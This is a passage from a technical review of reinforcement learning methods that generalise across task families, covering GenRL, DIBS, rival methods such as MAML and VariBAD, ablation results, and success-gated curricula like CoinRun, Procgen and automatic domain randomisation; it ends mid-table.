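At a vertex with more than one outgoing edge, GenRL must choose between the edges for a task it has never seen. It works backwards through the graph and lists, for each edge, the training tasks whose best route uses that edge. It then fits a decision tree, a classifier that compares its inputs with thresholds, to predict the edge from the task. The resulting condition is called a guard. For the branching car family the guard is i ≤ 4, so tasks up to number 4 go through the first waypoint and later ones go through the second.

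In the preprint's appendix, the tree takes the coordinates of the starting position as input rather than the task number, and the guard is i ≤ 5. The choice of input hardly matters, since the start moves one unit with each task and either input can be worked out from the other. But because the thresholds differ, the two versions send task 5 to different waypoints.

A tree of this kind repeats its last output for every task beyond the training range. This is correct for a family of tasks where the best route switches only once. If the best route switched back at task 12, a tree trained only on earlier tasks would keep sending the agent the wrong way.

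### The rival methods

In the published version, Subramanian and colleagues compare GenRL with five earlier methods. One is the state-machine method of Inala and colleagues, which has the advantage of a known model of the environment. Two are meta-learning methods, which train on many tasks to learn new ones quickly, and two are goal-conditioned methods, which give the policy its goal as an input.

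Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which learns starting weights θ. One gradient step on task i changes θ to θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss on that task and α is the step size. MAML chooses θ to minimise the total loss after the step, Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ). The starting weights are meant to be trained further on each new task, so MAML is not a zero-shot method. Subramanian and colleagues don't report whether they allowed it any gradient steps on the unseen tasks. If they allowed none, they tested the starting weights without the training that MAML is designed to include.

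*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adapts to a new task without changing its weights. It trains a recurrent network to estimate which task the agent is in from the states, actions and rewards so far, and the policy receives this estimate along with the current state. On a small grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched the possible cells systematically and matched the best possible behaviour from its third attempt. In GenRL's setting, VariBAD has to use part of a rollout to identify the task, which GenRL is given at the start. VariBAD also assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which is not true of extrapolation.

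*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem that an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may never receive a reward. Its method, HER, stores each failed rollout a second time as if the state it reached had been the goal, so every failure also serves as an example of reaching a different goal. On a puzzle in which the agent must flip n bits to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm solved cases up to n = 13 without HER and up to n = 50 with it.

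Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, trained a network to estimate the probability of reaching a goal within h steps after taking a given action. Standard methods discount later rewards, typically by a factor of 0.99 per step. An action that leads to the goal in five steps then scores 0.951 and one that needs seven scores 0.932, so a small estimation error can reverse their order. With h = 5, the two actions' probabilities of reaching the goal are 1 and 0. A user can also choose a small h for speed or a larger one for safety.

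The goal-conditioned methods are at a disadvantage in some of GenRL's task families, where only the starting point or a pendulum's mass changes and the goal input is the same for every task. If GenRL beats them there, this shows that knowing the task number helps, but not that the polynomial rule is the best way to use it.

### One policy or one per task

The ablations, versions of GenRL with parts removed, give more direct evidence on that question. All of them use ARS to train one policy for all tasks. The plainest version updates the policy on each training task in turn. Another combines the tasks with the soft minimum, and a third also gives the policy the task number. In the preprint, Subramanian and colleagues tested these versions and the state-machine method on three car families. Each cell gives the number of training tasks solved, then the number of unseen tasks solved, as medians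 of five runs with a success threshold of 0.9.

| Family | Training tasks | State machine | One policy | With soft minimum | With task number too | GenRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal move | 5 | 5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 4 |
| Only the start moves | 10 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 3 | 8 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| Only the start moves, with an obstacle | 10 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

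Giving the policy the task number as an input made little difference. With the obstacle present, that policy solved nine of the ten training tasks and none of the unseen ones. When a network has seen only the numbers 0 to 9, nothing in its training ensures that it responds sensibly to 10. GenRL instead uses the task number to set how many times it applies a fixed rule, so a larger number means more of the same change. Similarly, a state machine repeats its modes more often in a tighter parking space.

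The state-machine method solved 8 unseen tasks in the first family, while GenRL solved 4. In that family the start and the goal move together, so the car drives the same path each time, only further to the right, and a single program can repeat it. GenRL has to learn a rule that barely changes the movement, and errors in the coefficients compound with every step. The state machine does much worse when each task needs a different path, and it solved only one of the ten training tasks in each of the other families.

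GenRL's score on the first family also depends heavily on the set-up. The preprint's appendix repeats what appears to be the same experiment with six training tasks instead of five, and GenRL solves 11 to 13 unseen tasks, depending on how long it trains. The appendix doesn't give the state machine's results with six training tasks, so it doesn't show whether GenRL would still do worse.

In the published version, which omits the table, Subramanian and colleagues write that GenRL solves up to 99 unseen tasks in the simplest family, where the start and goal both move. In the preprint's appendix, GenRL solves up to 99 when only the start moves and at most 13 when both move. The difference matters because a single policy could in principle solve every task when the goal stays fixed, so the larger number comes from the family where the policy least needs to change between tasks.

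In another ablation, on the family where only the start moves, Subramanian and colleagues compared the linear rule with one that only adds a constant to each weight. Average success on the training tasks approached 1 with the linear rule but stayed around 0.2 with the constant rule. The constant rule is the linear rule with every κ₁ fixed at 1, so it has half as many coefficients to find. It still failed on the tasks it was trained on, whereas in the elbow example above it failed only on later tasks.

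### Block towers

The preprint includes five versions of the tower task, each with four blocks for training and four for testing. The arm drops the blocks in a box or stacks them vertically or horizontally, on the same side of the arm or the opposite one. GenRL moved every unseen block in all five versions, and neither the state-machine method nor the single-policy ablations did.

Subramanian and colleagues report that two stronger rivals, VariBAD and HER, generalise about as well as GenRL on these tasks. The test has only four unseen blocks, so several methods can reach the maximum, and it can't show how much further any of them would have generalised.

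GenRL's claimed advantage is that it trains in fewer steps. Its learning curves level off after about 10⁴ simulator steps, compared with 10⁵ for VariBAD and more than 10⁶ for HER. The GenRL figure is hard to reconcile with the settings in the preprint. Each update of the coefficients tests 30 random changes, each added and subtracted, on four training tasks with 15 steps per rollout, which takes 3,600 steps. At that rate, GenRL would have finished learning in fewer than three updates. Either the published runs used much smaller settings or the curves count something other than individual steps.

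### Branching routes

GenRL's clearest advantage is on the branching car tasks. It trained on six tasks and solved all six in every version.

| Branching family | Unseen tasks solved | Guard learned |
|---|---|---|
| Start moves, goal fixed | 7 | i ≤ 4 |
| Start and goal move | 5 | i ≤ 4 |
| Two branching levels in a row, start and goals move | 5 | i ≤ 4 at both levels |

None of the rival methods generalised meaningfully, partly because they have no mechanism for choosing a branch, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper on behavioural cloning. A policy that sees only the car's coordinates also can't tell whether the car has passed a waypoint, whereas GenRL's graph records this by switching to the next edge's policy. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the graph, the guards and the polynomial rule. A test with the same graph and guards but a single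 policy on each edge would have isolated the rule's effect.

### Changing the physics

In three standard control problems, the tasks differ in a physical quantity rather than in their start or goal. The six-task runs come from the published version, and the five-task runs and training ranges come from the preprint.

| Problem | What grows with each task | Range in the five-task runs | Unseen tasks solved, 5 training tasks | Unseen tasks solved, 6 training tasks |
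|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | pole length, by 0.4 | 0.4 to 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Pendulum | mass, by 0.1 | 1 to 1.4 | 12 | 20 |
| Acrobot | mass, by 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

If the 14 cart-pole tasks were the first 14 after training, the longest pole GenRL could balance was 7.6 units, nearly four times the longest it trained on. Subramanian and colleagues report that the other methods levelled off after far fewer tasks on Acrobot and also did worse on the other two problems.

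The counts don't show how difficult the extra tasks were. A longer pole tips over more slowly, so later cart-pole tasks may be easier than the early ones. A heavier pendulum takes more torque to lift, but a policy that already pushes hard enough for a mass of 1.4 may have some torque to spare for 2, and the test can't distinguish the effect of this spare torque from that of the rule. The single-policy ablations are the natural check, and Subramanian and colleagues state that these fell well short of GenRL across the experiments as a whole.

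### Limits that the developers name

Subramanian and colleagues write that GenRL works well in environments with few state and action dimensions but is still hard to scale up. The car has two state coordinates, and the arm has two joint angles. Part of the difficulty is the polynomial, since the random search must find two more coefficients for every weight added to the policy. They add that writing accurate specifications still takes considerable effort, though less than designing rewards.

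They also have no theoretical guarantee. The method gives no way to tell which families have policies that a polynomial can link, or for how many steps a learned rule will stay accurate. A guarantee would need some assumption about how fast the right policy changes with the task number. In the elbow example, the linear rule eventually fails even though the change is simple and smooth.

Adding training tasks makes GenRL's training less stable, although it might be expected to help by constraining the rule over a wider range. Subramanian and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that rewards from many tasks give the random search noisy and conflicting signals, while the policies it evaluates change with every update. Their retest, which used interpolation and more training tasks, reversed part of the earlier ranking. The ratios they report imply that VariBAD solved about twice as many unseen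 tasks as GenRL in total, though GenRL solved more than twice as many as MAML and did better than both on the branching tasks.

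## Training separate policies first, then fitting the rule

GenRL learns its policy-evolution rule from the rewards that the rule's own policies earn, and this works less well as the number of training tasks grows. DIBS, which Subramanian and colleagues introduced in June 2026, first trains a separate teacher policy on each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then fits the rule so that the policies the rule generates choose the same actions as the teachers. This second stage uses behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the recorded action for each recorded state. DIBS keeps GenRL's rule as a polynomial in the policy's weights and changes only how the coefficients are found.

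### Why extra training tasks destabilise GenRL

GenRL draws its initial template coefficients from a normal distribution, and applying the rule repeatedly magnifies their errors. If κ₁ for some weight starts at 1.5 and κ₀ at zero, the rule multiplies that weight by about 58 between task 0 and task 10. If κ₁ starts at 0.3 instead, the weight shrinks almost to zero. The first policies for the later tasks are therefore poor, yet their rewards are the only information GenRL has for improving the coefficients. Subramanian notes in the 2026 doctoral paper that poor policies produce poor feedback, which leads to weak updates to the rule.

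The feedback from different tasks also conflicts. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the shared parameters would help that task most. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives the usual definition, that two tasks conflict when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. A small step along one task's gradient then harms the other task.

A policy-evolution rule can cause this kind of conflict because each coefficient affects every task by a different amount. For example, a weight with κ₁ = 1 has the value w₀ + iκ₀ in task i. Raising it by 0.2 in task 2 requires raising κ₀ by 0.1, which raises it by 0.9 in task 9. If the policy was already doing well on task 9, its reward there falls, and a later update may reverse the change. GenRL's soft minimum can make these swings worse because it depends mostly on the worst-performing task, which may differ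 from one update to the next.

Other ways of training one model on many tasks have similar problems. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) tests a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded rollouts, on up to 160 tasks. Its average score fell as the number of tasks rose, steeply below 40 tasks and more gently above 80. With 20 to 80 tasks, the score also depended heavily on which tasks were included.

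GenRL is also limited because its search for coefficients is built around ARS, the random search method. When ARS can't learn a hard task, GenRL can't learn a rule for a family of such tasks, and it has no simple way to use a stronger algorithm.

### A teacher for each training task

DIBS trains its teachers in order of task number. The teacher for task i minimises

L_teacher = L_RL + λₓ‖π̂ᵢ − π̂ᵢ₋‖²,

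where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss for that task alone, π̂ᵢ is the teacher's list of weights, and π̂ᵢ₋ is the list for the previous training task. If the training tasks are 0, 5 and 10, the teacher for task 10 has to stay close to the teacher for task 5. The teacher for task 0 has no predecessor, so its penalty is zero.

The first term makes each teacher good at its own task. The second keeps the weights of neighbouring teachers similar. Without it they tend to diverge, because networks with very different weights can solve the same task. For instance, the eight units of a hidden layer can be put in any of 40,320 orders without changing the function the network computes.

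*NNiT* (2026), a paper on generating network weights, shows how different separately trained networks can be. It compared 35 networks trained in separate runs with 35 generated by another network, all for the same cube-picking task with a simulated robot. Both groups succeeded more than 99% of the time. The first layers of the trained networks looked alike because the networks all received the same inputs, but their later layers had little structure in common.

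Reordering hidden units can't cause the trouble in DIBS, though, because the second stage compares actions rather than weights. Two teachers that compute the same function give it identical examples, whatever order their units are in. The harmful drift is in behaviour. One teacher might approach a goal head-on and the next in a wide curve, and a single rule would have to produce both. The penalty on weights discourages this indirectly, since networks with nearly equal weights usually behave alike.

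The penalty also limits only the size of the changes between teachers, while fitting the rule requires the changes to be regular too. Small steps in random directions would satisfy the penalty but would not be easy to fit. Subramanian and colleagues tried values of λₓ from 0 to 0.01 and kept the largest that reduced the drift without making the teachers worse at their tasks.

### Choosing the states to imitate

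A teacher can label any state with an action, so DIBS has to choose which states to label. The states that the finished teacher visits in successful rollouts include too few of those that the policy from the rule may reach. Suppose a teacher always drives up the line x = 3 and the policy from the rule steers one degree off. The car soon reaches x = 3.2, where there are no examples, so its next action may be even worse.

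DIBS therefore collects candidate states from three sources:

- successful rollouts of the finished teacher;
- the replay buffer, a store of the states that the teacher visited during training, including its early exploration;
- resets of the environment, which give starting states, some of them randomised.

The second and third sources widen the coverage but bring in states where the teacher's own action is unreliable, because it rarely or never practised there. A confidence filter is meant to remove them. It is a classifier that learns from two collections of states for each task. The high-quality collection holds states from training rollouts that met the specification. The low-quality one holds states from early exploration, resets and rollouts that failed. The filter outputs a probability p(s) that state s is of high quality, and its loss is

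L_conf = average of −log p(s) over high-quality states + average of −log(1 − p(s)) over low-quality states.

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the state is of high quality and 2.30 if it is not, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The teacher and the filter are two outputs of one network, and DIBS trains them together on L_teacher + λ_conf L_conf.

DIBS then keeps a candidate state only if p(s) is at least a threshold τ, for which Subramanian and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is smallest when p(s) equals h/(h + l), where h and l are the state's frequencies in the high-quality and low-quality collections. A threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps a state if it is at least four times as common in the high-quality collection as in the low-quality one.

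This measures what DIBS needs only indirectly. A state from a failed early rollout counts against the teacher even if the finished teacher handles it well. Starting states are also ambiguous, since successful and failed rollouts both begin in them. Subramanian and colleagues report no run without the filter, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

### Fitting the rule

The second stage leaves the teachers alone and adjusts only the template coefficients κ, by minimising

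L_BC = Σᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ ‖πᵢ(s) − a‖²,

where the outer sum runs over the training tasks and the inner sum over the pairs (s, a) in Dᵢ, the filtered states for task i with the teacher's action for each. The policy πᵢ comes from applying the rule i times to the base policy. Dividing by |Dᵢ| stops a task with more examples from dominating the fit.

This loss removes both of GenRL's difficulties with rewards. The target action for each state stays the same however bad the current rule is, and each state has its own target, whereas GenRL gets a single reward for a whole rollout.

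It also makes the search much more efficient. A policy's actions are a known function of its weights, and the weights are a known function of κ, so DIBS can compute exactly how the loss changes with every coefficient. GenRL can't do this because its rewards depend on an environment with an unknown transition rule, so it has to estimate a direction from 30 random changes per update. That may be enough for the car, whose degree-one rule has 84 coefficients. But a degree-one rule for the larger of the two drones in the experiments has 35,850 coefficients if the network is the size Subramanian and colleagues gave its teachers, with 17,925 weights and biases.

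Imitation can still produce conflict between tasks. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that, in language models, the gradients of different tasks interfered more under supervised training than under reinforcement learning. It attributes this to supervised training making large, dense updates that overlap across tasks, while the reinforcement learning method it studied compares each answer with the average of a group, which cancels much of the overlap. Those models differ greatly from an eight-unit steering network, and GenRL's random search uses no such averaging. But the finding suggests that DIBS is stable as much because its teachers are fixed and compatible as because it switches to supervised learning.

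### Four environments and five rivals

Subramanian and colleagues tested DIBS in four simulated environments, with ten random seeds for each experiment.

| Environment | What the policy observes | What it sets | Teacher algorithm | Teacher network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | position on a plane | speed, heading | ARS | one layer of 8 units |
| Two-link arm | position of the arm's tip | two joint angles | PPO | one layer of 8 units |
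| SimpleDrone | position in space | three velocities | PPO | two layers of 64 units |
| DroneAttitude | position and two orientation angles | three velocities, two turning rates | PPO | two layers of 128 units |

The car and the drones had to visit between one and five goals in order, and the start and all the goals shifted to the right from one task to the next. Some families of car tasks added an obstacle, and others added one or two levels of branching, where the car had to choose between two waypoints. The arm moved towers of eight, nine or ten blocks to a box or a new stack, on the same side or the opposite one. The success threshold was again 0.9.

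The experiments compared DIBS with GenRL, VariBAD, MAML and two methods that train a single policy for the whole family. One of these uses ARS on the combined rewards. The other, plain imitation, fits one network to the teachers' examples from all the training tasks. The table gives the ratio of the number of tasks DIBS solved across all benchmarks to the number each other method solved.

| Rival | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
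|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| GenRL | 3.82 | 6.19 |
| Plain imitation | 3.94 | rival solved none |
| MAML | 10.83 | 14.04 |
| ARS, one policy | rival solved none | rival solved none |

These ratios don't show what share of the tasks DIBS solved, but they do show where its advantage comes from. Its lead over GenRL is much larger on unseen tasks than on training tasks. Per training task solved, DIBS solved about 1.6 times as many unseen tasks as GenRL. Its lead over VariBAD is practically the same on both kinds of task, so VariBAD's success on training tasks carried over to unseen ones at practically the same rate, even though it has no policy-evolution rule. DIBS came out ahead of VariBAD because it learned three times as many training tasks.

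That fits a pattern in the individual benchmarks, where methods that failed more of their training tasks as the set grew also tended to solve a smaller share of the unseen ones. Subramanian and colleagues report this trend without claiming a causal link.

Unlike GenRL, DIBS trains the teachers separately from the rule. In three of the four environments it also trains them with PPO, while GenRL is limited to ARS. ARS often failed to learn a strong controller on the taller towers, so some of DIBS's lead there must come from PPO. Being able to use PPO is a benefit of the design, but its use here makes it unclear how much the separation contributes by itself. The car task gives the cleanest evidence, because its teachers also learned with ARS. DIBS consistently beat GenRL on both branching versions of that task, so separating the stages helps there even without a stronger algorithm.

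The MAML figure deserves little weight. In a companion paper on evaluating generalisation, Subramanian and colleagues list zero inner-loop steps among their settings for MAML, which removes the gradient step on each task that the method is designed to use. If they kept that setting for the comparison with DIBS, MAML was in effect another single policy trained on all the tasks at once.

### Imitation without the rule

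Plain imitation learned from the same filtered examples as DIBS but solved no unseen tasks. Its results on the training tasks are less clear. Subramanian and colleagues write that it "scales well" as they add training tasks, but it solved slightly fewer of them in total than GenRL.

Much of this comes from how the single network combines the examples. It sees the agent's position but not the task number, while the goals move from task to task. Suppose two teachers for SimpleDrone reach the same point, where one flies left at speed 1 and the other flies right at speed 1. The network can give only one answer there, and the one with the smallest squared error is the average, a sideways speed of zero. Even where the teachers agree, nothing in the network's input identifies the current task as task 7, which lies between the training tasks 5 and 10.

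DIBS avoids both problems by generating a different policy for each task number. Plain imitation had no information for telling tasks apart, so the result shows that imitation needs such information, but not that the polynomial rule is the best way to provide it. A fairer comparison would be with an imitation network that takes the task number as an input.

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, made a comparison of that kind with an earlier two-stage method, HyperZero. They trained a separate agent for a million steps on each of several dozen settings of a simulated robot. In one family, a running robot had to reach target speeds from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.5, leaving out zero. They recorded ten rollouts from each agent, then trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given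 the task's settings, such as the target speed, it produces a whole policy. They compared it mainly with an ordinary network that received the same settings as extra inputs and learned from the same recordings with the same losses.

The hypernetwork did better in all three environments, whether the reward, the robot's body or both changed. At least on these robots, generating a policy for each task worked better than only giving a policy information about the task. *DCoPilot* (2026) applies the same approach to data centre operations. Its hypernetwork learns from separately trained policies and then generates new ones for unseen operating requirements.

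### Teachers without the neighbour penalty

Subramanian and colleagues also ran DIBS on SimpleDrone with λₓ set to zero, so that each teacher learned without regard to the one before. The number of unseen tasks solved in the best run fell from 26 to 3. The teachers had the same tasks and algorithm as before and one fewer constraint, so they probably did not become worse individually. More likely, they no longer formed a sequence that one rule could reproduce. DIBS therefore needs examples that are both good for each task and compatible from one task to the next. However, the ablation covers only one environment, and the published figures are for the best run, not the average.

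HyperZero's agents learned independently with no penalty of this kind, and its hypernetwork still came close to the performance of agents trained directly on the test settings. It had roughly 25 to 34 training tasks in the families where only the target speed varied, and it used a flexible network to map tasks to policies. The penalty may be necessary in DIBS mainly because its degree-one rule is so rigid, with just two coefficients for each weight however many tasks it must cover.

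The penalty is unhelpful for some families of tasks. When the right route switches from one side of an obstacle to the other partway through the family, neighbouring teachers ought to differ. For that case, Subramanian and colleagues dropped the penalty and fitted two rules instead of one.

### Single-goal tasks and the stated limits

VariBAD slightly outperformed DIBS on tasks with only one goal. VariBAD has to identify its task from experience, and Zintgraf and colleagues found that it could adapt within its first rollout. The task should be easy to identify in these families, because the agent's starting position changes with the task number.

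The tasks have up to five goals in a row, so the right action also depends on which goals the agent has already reached. VariBAD's results got worse as the number of goals increased. DIBS, like GenRL, splits the specification into reach-avoid stages and fits a rule for each. DIBS's lead on longer tasks therefore comes from this division as well as from how it learns the rule. Only DIBS and GenRL had much success on the branching tasks, because the other methods have no mechanism for choosing a branch.

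Subramanian and colleagues name three limits of DIBS. The first is that it depends on strong teachers. If a teacher fails on a hard task, its examples distort the rule, and because one set of coefficients serves the whole family, this can also hurt performance on tasks whose own teachers were good. Another is that as the number of training tasks grows, the rule has more teachers to match and may need larger networks, which have more coefficients and are harder to fit.

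The last is tuning. The ranges that Subramanian and colleagues searched give 1,875 combinations of the three sampling rates, the filter's threshold and the weight on its loss, without counting λₓ or the number of examples per task, which they varied from 500 to 5 million. They chose the settings using only the training tasks, not the unseen ones. A new environment may need another search. DIBS also has to train a full teacher for every training task, so the amount of training in its first stage grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

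### Between the first task and the last

Every DIBS experiment tests interpolation, because the training tasks always include the first and last of the family, with the rest spaced evenly between them. With ten blocks and a spacing of three, for example, the arm would train on tasks 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the other six would be unseen. A wider spacing makes the interpolation harder.

Subramanian and colleagues used the tower to test how well GenRL extrapolates from the top four blocks to the bottom four. The elbow angles from the earlier example show how much extrapolation can increase the error. A rule that only added a constant, fitted to tasks 0 to 3, was 8 degrees off by task 7. If the constant is instead fitted to tasks 0 and 7, the rule is exact at both ends and at most 3.4 degrees off in between, because the teacher for task 7 stops the error from building up.

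A rule of this form is still not guaranteed to interpolate correctly. When the training tasks are an even number of steps apart, two different rules can agree on all of them and disagree on every odd-numbered task. An example is a single weight that starts at 2, with training tasks 0, 2 and 4.

| Rule | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w → 0.5w + 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
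| w → −0.5w + 15 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

Both rules have the same imitation loss, because it is computed only on tasks 0, 2 and 4. The weight changes smoothly under the first rule and jumps back and forth under the second. The loss doesn't favour the smooth rule, so which one DIBS finds depends on where its search starts and which direction it takes. Its strong results on unseen tasks suggest that it usually finds a smooth rule, or at least one whose policies work on tasks between the training ones.

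Interpolation may be enough for a finite family whose last task is known and within reach. For example, a warehouse robot with a ten-block tower can practise on the bottom block. The results are much less informative about families that continue past the hardest training task. Handling those families was the original appeal of a rule that can run for any number of steps. In their companion paper on evaluation, Subramanian and colleagues did test extrapolation, training several methods on the first four or five tasks of each family and testing them on the next six or fifteen. They included GenRL, VariBAD and MAML, but not DIBS.

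## Training pools that grow when the agent succeeds

GenRL and DIBS train on a short list of tasks that the researchers choose before training begins. Other researchers give the agent hundreds or thousands of related tasks, or start it on a few easy ones and add harder ones as it improves. An agent's training pool is the set of tasks it is currently practising on, and a gate is a rule that enlarges the pool once the agent's success passes a set threshold.

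### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game, CoinRun, to measure how the size of the pool affects success on new tasks. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward. A program builds each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on pools of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same program. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the better of two networks.

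| Levels in the pool | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The middle column barely changes, so an agent that fails a third of new levels performs about as well in training as one that fails 2% of them.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game and the network. In randomly built mazes up to 25 cells wide, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. CoinRun agents with a smaller network still did slightly worse on new levels than on training levels when trained on 16,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also raised the test score while keeping the pool at 500 levels. Standard remedies for overfitting all helped,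 and adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped most.

In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins and moving monsters, the average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600 and rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The rise is surprising because a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large pool, since skills from the easy levels help the agent with the hard ones. A gate is designed to produce this effect by putting the easy tasks first.

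The follow-up was Procgen, a set of 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agent always began on level 1, reached each later level only by completing the one before, and went back to level 1 after any failure. It rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. Agents became competent on the first several levels, but almost nothing they learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

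That set-up is itself a simple gate, because success unlocks the next level. It failed because the pool never grew beyond about twenty levels, which the agent could memorise. Inductive task families have similarly few training tasks, and GenRL and DIBS work with so few only because they build in an assumption about how one task leads to the next.

Procgen became a standard test. A 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used it to compare methods across all its games. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called the 200-level set-up common practice. Because 200 levels is far fewer than 10,000, scores from this set-up measure how well a method copes with few training levels, and a large gap between training and test scores is expected.

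### The gate as an algorithm

Most gates follow the same steps:

1. Start with a pool of one task or a few easy ones.
2. Train the policy on tasks from the pool.
3. Run the policy on the hardest tasks in the pool and average its success.
4. If the average reaches an upper bar, add slightly harder tasks. If it falls to a lower bar, withdraw the hardest ones. Otherwise leave the pool alone.
5. Go back to step 2, until training ends.

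Step 3 uses the hardest tasks because the average success rate over the whole pool can hide a failure. A policy that always solves nine tasks and never solves the tenth averages 90%, so a 90% threshold would let the pool grow to eleven tasks.

The gap between the two thresholds keeps the pool stable. With a single threshold, a policy whose true success rate equalled it would score above it about half the time by chance, so the pool would keep growing and shrinking although the policy had not changed.

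### Widening simulations for a robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used simulation alone to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. A simulator never gets friction, weight or motor delays exactly right, so researchers often vary them at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. Instead of having someone choose the ranges, automatic domain randomisation (ADR) sets them with a gate.

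Each physical quantity has a range, and the simulator draws a value from it for every run. At the start, both ends of each range sit at the value measured on the real robot, so the pool contains a single environment. In half of the runs, ADR picks one quantity at random and sets it to one end of its range, while drawing the others as usual. It records how many goals in a row the policy reaches. Once it has 240 results for that end, it averages them. An average of 20 or more moves the end outward by 0.02, and an average of 10 or less moves it inward by the same amount. (The published pseudocode adds 0.02 after a good result at either end. Read literally, this would narrow the range from below, so an implementation needs the opposite sign there.)

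A bar of 20 requires a high success rate, even though a run can continue to 50 goals. If every goal had the same independent chance of success, the agent would need a chance of about 96% per goal to average 20 in a row, and about 91% to average 10. The gap between the bars is also wide compared with the noise. A count between 0 and 50 has a standard deviation of at most 25, so an average of 240 counts has a standard error of at most 1.6.

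Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. They measured the breadth of the pool as the average logarithm of the range widths, which the table shows as a typical width. Success is the average number of goals reached in a row, from 500 simulated trials and 10 trials on the real hand.

| Policy | Typical range width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
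|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-set ranges and the large ADR policy, because both trained for the same time on the same hardware. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation and much worse on the robot. The simulated test used ranges very similar to its training ranges, so its score there was a poor guide to how it would perform on a machine outside them. The last two policies trained for longer and with more computing power, so their gains do not come from wider ranges alone.

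Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points and trained new policies from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed. All of them learned more slowly than the policy trained with ADR, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer it took.

The test on the cube itself was a fixed scramble that needs 43 successful turns and flips. The best policy averaged 26.8, finished the whole sequence in two trials out of ten, and reached the halfway mark in six. One of the failed trials stopped at 42. The cube in these trials had internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from cameras, it never completed the sequence.

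Akkaya and colleagues found signs that the policy used its memory to adapt to the particular hand and cube. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. Resetting the memory partway through made the policy slow again for a while. So a broad pool taught the policy to work out which environment it was in, much as VariBAD does by design. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) later maximised the breadth of the ranges directly, whereas ADR only reports it.

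### Lessons with an exam

ADR's pool grows along continuous ranges. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) instead increases the number of objects in a puzzle when the agent succeeds. In its blocks world, an agent rearranges blocks one at a time to match a target arrangement. The agent earns 1 for finishing and loses 0.01 for each move.

The network takes true-or-false facts about pairs of objects, such as whether one block is above another, and applies the same small network to every pair. The number of weights therefore does not depend on the number of blocks, and a policy trained on 12 blocks can run on 50. Like the state machines for parking, the network can handle bigger tasks by reusing the same parts more often.

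Training consisted of 11 lessons, with 2 blocks in the first and 12 in the last. After each round of practice, the agent took an exam of 3,000 new puzzles from its three most recent lessons. The pass mark was 95% for the first lesson and rose by half a point per lesson to 100% for the last. The method had no lower threshold, so an agent that failed an exam stayed on its current lesson. Solved and failed exam puzzles were stored separately, and 40% of later practice came from the failed set.

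| | Robot hand (ADR) | Neural Logic Machines |
|---|---|---|
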